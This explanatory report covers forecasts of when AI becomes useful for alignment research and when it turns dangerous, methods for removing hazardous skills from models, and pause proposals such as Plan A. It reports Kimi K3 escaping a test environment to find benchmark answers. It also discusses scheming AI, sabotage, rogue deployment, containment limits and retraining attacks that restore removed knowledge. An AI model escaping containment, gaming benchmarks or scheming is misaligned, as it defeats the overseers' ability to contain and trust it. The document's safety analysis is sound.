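*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes how AI might advance from unreliable assistants to superintelligence. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion occurs late that year (AI Futures Project, *Our first project*). Superintelligence follows in 2028, which implies a gap of one to two years after coding is automated.

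A later closing date is also defensible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author co-wrote the forecast, says a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, after automating enough of the economy to survive without them. That would make the window about three years long.

*AI 2027* depicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving in 2027, the single year its authors thought most likely. Their median dates, by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later because they also thought it could take much longer. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives medians of 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the same forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

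The group now uses two milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By January 2026, the median forecasts for the second milestone had moved later, to December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland.

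Coding agents then improved faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, so the implied gap between the two milestones stayed at roughly one year for Kokotajlo and three for Lifland.

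New measurements explain only part of the change. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80%-reliability time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 to recommend a policy, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that on the scenario's default path, without government action, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Their stated range for smarter-than-human AI is much wider, at one to ten years. Research for the scenario's Takeoff Forecast led them to simulate the training of each new model, which makes their predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

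### Three methods for one milestone

AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) uses three methods to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates time horizons, and another the revenue of the leading AI company. AI Futures Project prefers the third, which extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 now and will be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and that the gain doubles every five months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of about May 2028.

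The forecast date depends heavily on the starting uplift. A METR experiment found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Using 1.2 as the starting value and keeping the other inputs the same makes the date a year later, about May 2029.

All three methods gave similar dates, as did a fourth check based on how closely events have followed *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. But these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow it down, the milestones could come later without the forecasts being wrong.

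### Greenblatt's estimates, and a trap in comparing medians

In February 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate AI research by early 2029 and a 50% chance that it would by early 2033. He expected progress to speed up by perhaps 20 times for a few months or years after that, but thought it might barely speed up at all.

In spring 2026, he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). His median for "AI R&D parity" was early 2031. Parity means that a company would do better to fire everyone working in a field than to go back to the AI of 2020.

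Greenblatt's median forecast for top-expert-dominating AI is about three and a half years after his median for parity, but he expects the time between the two milestones to be only about 1.75 years. These figures are consistent because each step could take much longer than expected.

A developer that estimates the window's length by subtracting a forecaster's median opening date from the median closing date could expect far more time than the forecaster does. Suppose the window is equally likely to open in one, two or six years and, whenever it opens, equally likely to close one, two or six years later. Its median length is two years. Across the nine equally likely combinations, the median closing date is seven years away. The median opening date is two years away, so subtracting gives five years, more than twice the median length.

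Ajeya Cotra's median forecasts, which Greenblatt quotes for comparison, are early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in production. Production parity includes physical industry, so AI could become dangerous well before then.

### OpenAI's two targets

Companies also set targets. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). OpenAI now gives the second date as March 2028.

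OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

These numbers measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, which is easier to measure than what the agents achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the 3.1 figure doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

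Still, by December 2026 OpenAI had an intern by its own modest definition, which covers well-defined tasks under human direction. It did not have a researcher that could run a project by itself. This is consistent with the experiments in which agents handled the engineering but chose poor research directions.

OpenAI has not said when it expects the window to close, and says it does not yet know how to safely reach fully automated self-improvement. Its models have already reached one of its own danger thresholds. It rated GPT-6.2 models Critical for hacking in November 2026, 16 months before the automated researcher is due.

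### The gaps these dates imply

The table uses Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April medians. It pairs the default path in *AI 2040* with Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder, which mixes a scenario with a personal forecast.

| Forecast | Opening | Closing | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Early 2027 | 2028 | One to two years |
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | About one year |
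| *AI 2040*, default path | Mid-2028 | 2030 | About two years |
| Cotra | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 | About two and a half years |
| Lifland | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 | About three years |
| Greenblatt | Early 2031 | Second half of 2034 | Three and a half years between medians, but a median gap of 1.75 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | No date | Unknown |

The length of the gap depends as much on the choice of milestone as on the choice of forecaster. In February 2026, AI was already useful for alignment experiments that could be scored reliably. Measured from then, the gap is more than three years in Kokotajlo's forecast and more than seven in Lifland's.

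The window could also close much earlier. If Cotra is right about when agents could set up a lasting rogue deployment, and if that ability makes the risk unmanageable, the window closes around February 2027. That is a year after it opened for scored experiments and before most of the opening dates in the table.

### Which research speeds up first

Forecasts of automated AI research usually treat it as one activity, but one forecaster asked in what order AI would make ten research areas ten times faster. Five were in safety: interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge), AI control, and tests of dangerous capabilities. The other five were in capabilities: pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, training data, agent software, and the efficiency of training and running models.

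The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 the most favourable to automation. He based the scores on his own judgement, after skimming papers in each field, and on ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. He then took a weighted average. The table gives the average score for each group of five.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, quick feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
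| Limited by labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new ideas | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Agent software scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. Pre-training algorithms were the exception among the capabilities areas, scoring 5.37, below three of the safety areas, because they need so much computing power.

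The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out, because safety research loses about as much on feedback as it gains from needing less computing power. The smaller factors therefore decide the result. The weight on computing power would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for the two groups to tie, so the ranking would stay the same under a fairly large change in that weight. The scores behind the ranking are still rough guesses.

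A commenter argued that capabilities research would lose some of its advantage over alignment research once models can do week-long tasks. Testing whether a new model is better may then take weeks, while many alignment experiments can still use short tasks.

The study gives an order but no dates, because a difference of 1.24 points doesn't convert into months. Africa gives dates for different kinds of alignment work. In March 2026, he expected AI to automate nearly all well-specified technical work within six to 12 months (September 2026 to March 2027). He expected only about a twofold gain, over the 18 months his forecast covered, in turning vague concerns into precise questions. On that view, the window for conceptual research opens no earlier than September 2027, after the earliest closing date above.

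### How earlier forecasts turned out

Long-range forecasts have moved by decades. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and had moved to 2027 by the end of 2022. It has since moved later and then earlier again.

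Short-range forecasts have done better, at least for useful skills. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* graded 421 people on predictions for the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
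| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk level to High | 30% chance | It did |

The forecasters were close on research skills, which bear on when the window opens, but underestimated the hacking and biological risks that bear on when it closes. This is only one year of results, and an event given a 30% chance should happen fairly often. They also underestimated the combined revenue of three leading AI companies by almost half. Cotra, who came third, thought her own forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

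*AI 2027* has been right about the direction of AI progress but has overestimated its speed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the estimate was 70% to 90%. AI Futures Project thinks the scenario's early-2026 chapter, which covers coding automation, was accurate. But in the scenario, the leading company is secure against criminal gangs and insiders by mid-2026. AI Futures Project no longer thinks Anthropic or OpenAI meets that standard, because neither is yet secure against its own agents. When countermeasures are weaker than expected, the window closes sooner, even if capabilities are developing more slowly than forecast.

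Other forecasts have a mixed record or are still open:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded its main predictions as three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The clear miss was that open models would fade.
- Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected events to clearly disprove this by mid-2027. He also noted that Anthropic had not made clear how likely it thought its prediction was.
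- In a survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, gave 8%. METR's later assessment of Anthropic makes both figures look low.

None of these surveys asked how long AI would be useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. Half of Epoch AI's forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but a single date doesn't give the length of that period.

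### Why the closing date is less precise

Forecasters can check their predictions of when the window opens against several existing measurements, such as time horizons, coding uplift and spending on agents. They have no similar measurements for when it closes. That depends on security, the goals of AI systems and how governments respond, and the clearest evidence that the risk had become unmanageable would be a catastrophe.

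A closing date calculated by adding the length of a takeoff to the arrival date of the Automated Coder includes the uncertainty in both. In August, Brendan Halstead, the third author of the update, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His forecast leaves a 20% chance that even the opening is more than eight years away.

For the time after that, Halstead had to set limits partly by assumption. He randomly assigned each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. In a quarter of the simulations, he also set a minimum of six months to allow for delays his model might have missed.

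Lifland has written that his biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo over takeoff is about how fast AI's research taste improves. Research taste is the skill of choosing promising experiments and learning from them. As of August, the best evidence either had was a test its developers had not yet published.

### What agreement between forecasts is worth

Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and this made him slightly more confident. But one person chose the inputs for all three methods, which also feed into the same model of AI progress. The group tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs.

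The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for uplift partly because he respects Lifland's and Greenblatt's views, and Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*. Nearly all the forecasters rely on METR's time horizons, which are based on tidy software tasks. If those tasks turn out to be a poor guide to research, the forecasts will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

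Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Epoch AI's forecasters came mainly from social media and a newsletter about AI, and three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In 2021, Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were more likely to believe in them. He later decided he had badly underestimated progress, so a forecaster can overcorrect for this bias.

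OpenAI defined the research intern and judged for itself whether it had built one, and it benefits commercially if customers and investors believe it is meeting its targets. A group that campaigns for a slowdown has some reason to emphasise early dates, although the AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Companies can also gain from playing down danger. Some of Epoch AI's forecasters guessed too low on hacking scores partly because they expected developers to avoid reporting high ones.

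Disagreement among forecasters with largely the same information may be more useful than their agreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, a workplace and most of their evidence, yet their April median forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI were about four years apart. When a reader pointed out in August that their forecasts were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

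## Making models strong at alignment research and weak at dangerous tasks

Developers can influence when the window opens and closes by changing which skills a model has. Removing dangerous skills would keep the window open longer, and improving the skills the model lacks for alignment research would open it sooner. So far, researchers have had the most success at removing factual knowledge about biology. Hacking skills are much harder to remove without losing coding ability, and AI research skills may be impossible to separate from alignment research skills.

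### Filtering the training data

A developer can prevent a model from learning about a subject by deleting text on it before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered text.

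Their filter has two steps. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and flags about 8% of documents. A small language model then reads the flagged documents and rejects those it rates as hazardous. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the second step and deleted every flagged document.

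A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the standard test of this knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

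Filtering also held up well against retraining, which matters most for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can train it further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But that attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined attacker could run a much longer one.

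A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. An agent with web search could therefore look up much of what its training left out. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add less. A company that keeps its weights private could also restore the missing knowledge for trusted users only, by giving them access to a database of the filtered facts.

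### Unlearning

Filtering requires training a model from scratch. Unlearning methods instead try to suppress knowledge in a model that already has it. One of them, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity, which researchers can represent as a list of numbers. If *h*(*x*) is the original activity on a text *x* and *h*′(*x*) is the activity after unlearning, the method trains the model towards two goals:

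- *h*′(*x*) ≈ *h*(*x*) for harmless text, so that the model works as before;
- *h*′(*x*) · *h*(*x*) = 0 for hazardous text, so that the new activity points in an unrelated direction and the model can't process the text properly.

Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice biology test, but it was much easier to undo. Further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons quickly restored the suppressed knowledge, which suggests that this kind of unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

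The two methods work well together, because circuit breaking can stop a model from using a hazardous passage that someone supplies. But no combination the researchers tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such a passage. Teaching a model false facts about biology didn't work and often raised its score on the tests.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering dangerous material out of training data depends on labeling documents accurately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. For every 100 hazardous documents in the training data, it would delete 98, along with about 125 harmless ones. A more lenient filter would keep more useful text but also miss more hazardous text.

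Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, lets the model learn from hazardous text but confines the knowledge to one part of the network. Training normally uses gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, so that chosen text alters only a chosen part. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which works as follows:

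- The developer reserves a small part of the network for hazardous knowledge. In one experiment, this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer.
- Text labelled hazardous changes only the reserved part, because the developer sets the gradients for all other parameters to zero.
- During training on text labelled safe, the developer switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
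- Text with no clear label trains the whole network as usual.
- After training, the developer deletes the reserved part by setting its parameters to zero.

The method tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved part has begun to handle a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the reserved part too, so deleting that part also removes much of what the model learned from the unlabelled text. Earlier methods of this kind still worked when the labels caught only half the hazardous text.

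Shilov and colleagues tested their version by removing biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. For any given level of general knowledge, it removed more biology than deleting the biology articles, and also more than deleting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. It needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. The researchers then measured how much biology text each model needed to relearn what it had lost:

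| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was as hard to undo as the stricter filter, and undoing it took seven times as much retraining as undoing unlearning. But the model had only 254 million parameters, and the largest current models are thousands of times bigger. In a separate test, hazardous knowledge leaked less into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That trend is encouraging, but it was measured only in models far smaller than frontier models.

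*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The method retrains an existing model so that hazardous text changes only certain experts and general text changes only the others. On general text, it also keeps the router from choosing the hazardous experts by setting their scores to minus infinity. The other experts then lose the hazardous knowledge they held, because nothing in their training reinforces it. The parts of the network that all tokens share stay frozen, so the method would not remove any hazardous knowledge stored there.

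A developer that confines knowledge in this way could keep two versions of one model, a complete one for vetted biologists and a reduced one for everyone else, including its own alignment agents. With filtering, it would have to train two models.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open-weight model, after deliberately reducing its hacking ability. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task.

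*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed hacking ability rising steadily as this later training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to get the program to run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

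| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, hacking ability would have risen by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still gained the other five-sixths, even though Moonshot had removed the security material it could find. Moonshot may have missed some, but a model that gets better at reading code, finding errors and working through long tasks will probably get better at hacking too.

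An attacker could also make up for the cuts by trying more often. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the uncut version's score of 90.5% would mean a 54% chance of success per attempt, and the released model's 81% would mean 43%. The released model would then need only one or two more attempts per task to match the uncut version. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the released model may be unable to solve some of them with any number of attempts.

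Moonshot wanted only to avoid making AI better at hacking than it already was, and says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The cuts may have achieved Moonshot's aim, but they did not make the model weak at hacking. In the earlier example, the same cut of about a tenth would lower Model B's cyberattack score from 80 to about 72, still above the company's limit of 70.

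It is unclear how much the cuts weakened K3.1 Pro's useful skills. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The model clearly still codes well, but measuring any loss would require a coding score for the uncut version. Moonshot's hacking test is also internal, and it doesn't measure how quickly someone with the weights could train the missing material back in.

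Government tests offer an outside check on the starting point, Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that K3 never achieved full code execution on 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the models best at hacking achieved it on 20 on average. NIST describes these evaluations as preliminary. Repeating them on K3.1 Pro would show how much of its improvement on Moonshot's test carries over to other tests.

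Removing knowledge from a model also leaves its habits in place. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. A model with less security training might fail to escape, but it could be just as likely to try.

### The skills a handoff would need

Alignment research also needs skills that models currently lack. In Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AI, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny describe what a model should be like before a handoff. Besides conceptual, safety and strategic skills, they want it to form accurate beliefs in general, for instance by making well-calibrated forecasts and avoiding motivated reasoning. Companies might otherwise neglect these skills.

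The model doesn't need to excel at everything, because strengths can make up for weaknesses. Greenblatt and Stastny see a case for making it extremely good at a few narrow skills, such as mathematical proof, if a line of safety research depends on them. But they want no more general ability than the job requires, which means staying close to Min-H. They worry most about general ability at opaque reasoning, which a model does without writing it down, because that ability makes hidden misalignment more likely.

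They mostly reject the idea that finishing the safety work sooner would justify the extra risk of a smarter model, because people would already be the bottleneck. Suppose a project would take people two years, and people also need three months to prepare a safe handoff. An AI working 20 times as fast as people would finish the project in about five weeks, for a total of 18 weeks. An AI working 500 times as fast would finish in a day and a half, for a total of 13 weeks. The second AI is 25 times as fast as the first but reduces the total time by little more than a quarter.

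Their main proposal for improving judgement is to train models on tasks that require judgement but can still be scored, such as forecasting or making decisions in games whose rules are partly unknown. Developers could also pay experts to grade work that a computer can't, and run experiments to find out which kinds of training carry over to conceptual research. They could test the result by checking whether a model rediscovers findings that safety organisations have never published, since those can't have been in its training data.

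Greenblatt and Stastny expect commercial pressure to drive some of the progress on tasks that are hard to check, because customers want help with them. But companies might instead train more on tasks that can be scored and rely on some of the improvement carrying over to the others. The model could then have far more general ability than a handoff requires by the time its judgement is good enough.

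### Whether better judgement would help capabilities research as much

Critics of the plan object that capabilities research needs the same skills as alignment research. Models struggle with AI research partly because they reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable where nobody can check the answer. Techniques that improve one kind of reasoning also tend to improve others. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and it helped lead to today's reasoning models, which are better at nearly everything.

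The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues support this objection, because the agents showed the same poor judgement on an alignment question and an ordinary machine-learning one. Training that fixed this judgement would probably improve both kinds of research. It could also speed up takeoff and so shorten the window.

An improvement that speeds up both alignment and capabilities research can still favour alignment if it speeds up alignment more. Suppose better judgement in models makes alignment research 50% faster and capabilities research 20% faster. Developers would then do 25% more alignment research for each advance in capability (1.5 ÷ 1.2). But any work that AI doesn't speed up, such as negotiating a treaty or building support for a pause, would have 17% less time before AI reached a given level. If both kinds of research sped up equally, developers would do no more alignment research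 per advance, and the work that AI doesn't speed up would still have less time.

Supporters of the plan have a second argument, which doesn't depend on research speed. If developers can train a less capable model to the level of judgement a handoff requires, that model will be worse at scheming. Scheming well takes skills that conceptual research doesn't, such as planning without leaving readable traces and telling a test from a real opportunity. Better judgement might help a schemer too, but the model would still be less dangerous than a more capable one with the same judgement.

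This works only if the developer stops at the required level. A company that trains the largest model it can by a fixed date would get a model just as large and somewhat better at strategy, whatever its aims. The benefit also shrinks if no handoff takes place, because people's ability to check the research would then limit progress more than the AI's judgement would.

The critics' other main objection is that trustworthiness is scarcer than skill. A model that could do excellent conceptual research would be of limited use if it flattered its users, hid its mistakes or had aims of its own. Judgement may improve anyway as models grow and companies work on it for their own reasons, but reliable honesty might not. The critics therefore think safety researchers should work directly on alignment, for example by stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. This would also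 be less likely to speed up capabilities research.

Greenblatt and Stastny partly agree. They think that for a developer that takes reasonable precautions and has months of lead time, most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. On the path they expect by default, slightly more of the risk comes from AI that isn't scheming but still isn't aligned, wise or competent enough for the job than from scheming. Improving judgement therefore matters more if companies hand over important work in a hurry.

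The evidence on judgement is mixed. Models are getting steadily better at assessing arguments, which supports the view that some of these skills will arrive without special effort, but they still choose poorly between research proposals. A reasonable compromise would be to build tests of judgement now and wait to train hard on it until a developer is willing to stop at a chosen level. Publishing the tests carries some risk because a rival could use them as training targets.

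### Which dangerous skills are separable

How well a developer can shape a profile depends on how much each dangerous skill overlaps with alignment research.

| Dangerous skill | What it relies on | Overlap with alignment research | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Specialist facts and laboratory know-how | Small | Filtering cut knowledge to chance on one test, with no measured loss elsewhere |
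| Hacking | Programming, debugging and persistence, plus security knowledge | Large | Removing security data undid about a sixth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's gain |
| AI research | Running experiments and choosing good ones | Nearly complete for experimental work | Agents failed at both kinds of research for similar reasons |

Biology is the easiest dangerous field to separate from alignment research. An alignment researcher rarely needs to know how a virus spreads, so an alignment agent could work almost as well without that knowledge. But the published tests measure factual knowledge in fairly small models, not whether a person could make a weapon with a model's help. A very capable model might also work out some missing facts from general chemistry and biology, or find them online.

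Hacking is harder to separate from the skills alignment research needs, because much of it is ordinary programming used for a different purpose. Some safety work also requires hacking, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to contain AI. Developers can still remove specialist security material from the training data, but this will probably reduce hacking ability only modestly, so they should rely mainly on monitoring, restricted access and better-defended software.

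AI research is the hardest case, because alignment experiments and capabilities research use nearly the same skills. A filter that removed papers on how to train models would also remove much of what an alignment researcher needs to know. Anthropic nevertheless limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Knowledge of how to do very large training runs efficiently might be a good target for removal, because many alignment experiments use small models. Researchers could test this by confining that knowledge to a removable part of a network, deleting that part, and comparing the model's scores on alignment experiments with its scores on speeding up large training runs.

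If the two sets of scores fell together, developers could not build a model that helps with alignment research but not capabilities research. They would have to decide which research to use the model for and when to stop making it more capable.

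## Proposals to hold capability at a useful level

A company that stops improving its models loses revenue and lead time, and a government that makes it stop takes the blame. Most proposals therefore assume that people can hold capability back only for a limited time, so the timing matters.

### When to pause

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith sees a reason to save a limited pause for the sweet spot, because a month of pausing allows more research once AI speeds up the work. Waiting longer would mean working with systems that could already disempower humanity. He concedes that the sweet spot is more frightening than earlier stages. Countermeasures may be all that keeps models at that stage from taking control, and the models are good enough to speed up development of the next generation if someone lets them.

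Carlsmith also gives reasons not to wait before pausing. An early pause might make a later one easier, because companies and governments would practice coordinating and start building ways to check on one another. People who race toward dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment also give others good reason to doubt them. He doesn't think either argument is decisive.

The choice depends on how likely the later pause is. Suppose, for illustration, that a company can pause for a total of 12 months, and that AI speeds up its alignment research 1.4 times now and five times later. If it pauses for all 12 months later, it gets as much research done as it would in 60 months without AI. If it pauses for three months now and nine later, it gets about 49 months' worth. But if the later pause has only a 30% chance of happening, both plans yield about 18 months' worth on average.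 If pausing early also raised that chance to 40%, the second plan would yield about 22.

Even a pause that works perfectly has a downside. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith assumes that people have a 0.75% chance of dying each year, that civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, and that safe superintelligence would end both. On those assumptions, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose future counts. He thinks alignment research could easily achieve that each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and favours a shorter delay, lasting at most a few years, once developers have the most advanced AI they can make safe.

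The main proposals differ in who has to agree and how much time they could buy:

| Proposal | Who has to agree | Where capability stops | Time it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The US and Chinese governments | Under a rising ceiling, then at the level of top human experts | About a decade |
| Plan S | The same governments | Well before that level | Possibly decades |
| Plan C | One leading company | At Min-H | Most of a lead of one to 12 months |
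| Compute reallocation | AI companies, or their government | Nowhere in particular, since it only slows research | About a year |

### Plan A: a verified deal

Plan A is the policy that Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend in *AI 2040*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains it in *Introducing Plan A*. In 2029, the United States and China agree to slow down together. Each expects the other to cheat if it can, so the deal has to work without trust:

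1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips, and only a few factories can make them.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

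Existing companies keep training and selling models, but under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. The ceiling rises quickly from the early 2030s and stops in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. Safety at that level depends mainly on containing the models inside secure data centres, so the ceiling has to stop below Max-C, the highest capability level at which containment works.

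Huge numbers of these models then work on alignment. They first help make models at their own level honest and cooperative, and then try to design systems that people can understand or even prove safe. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the pause can continue indefinitely if the models fail. In the scenario, they succeed by about 2040. People then give AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

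China has its own reason to sign, because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. Carlsmith adds that the incentives may be better than those of an ordinary arms race. In his example, one country puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has a strong reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so the country would prefer to hold back as long as it thought a future shared with its rival was at least 56% as good as one it dominated (0.5 ÷ 0.9). A government that didn't believe in the risk would rush regardless.

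### What could break Plan A

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that China hides the other 1.5% of its computing power and trains the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

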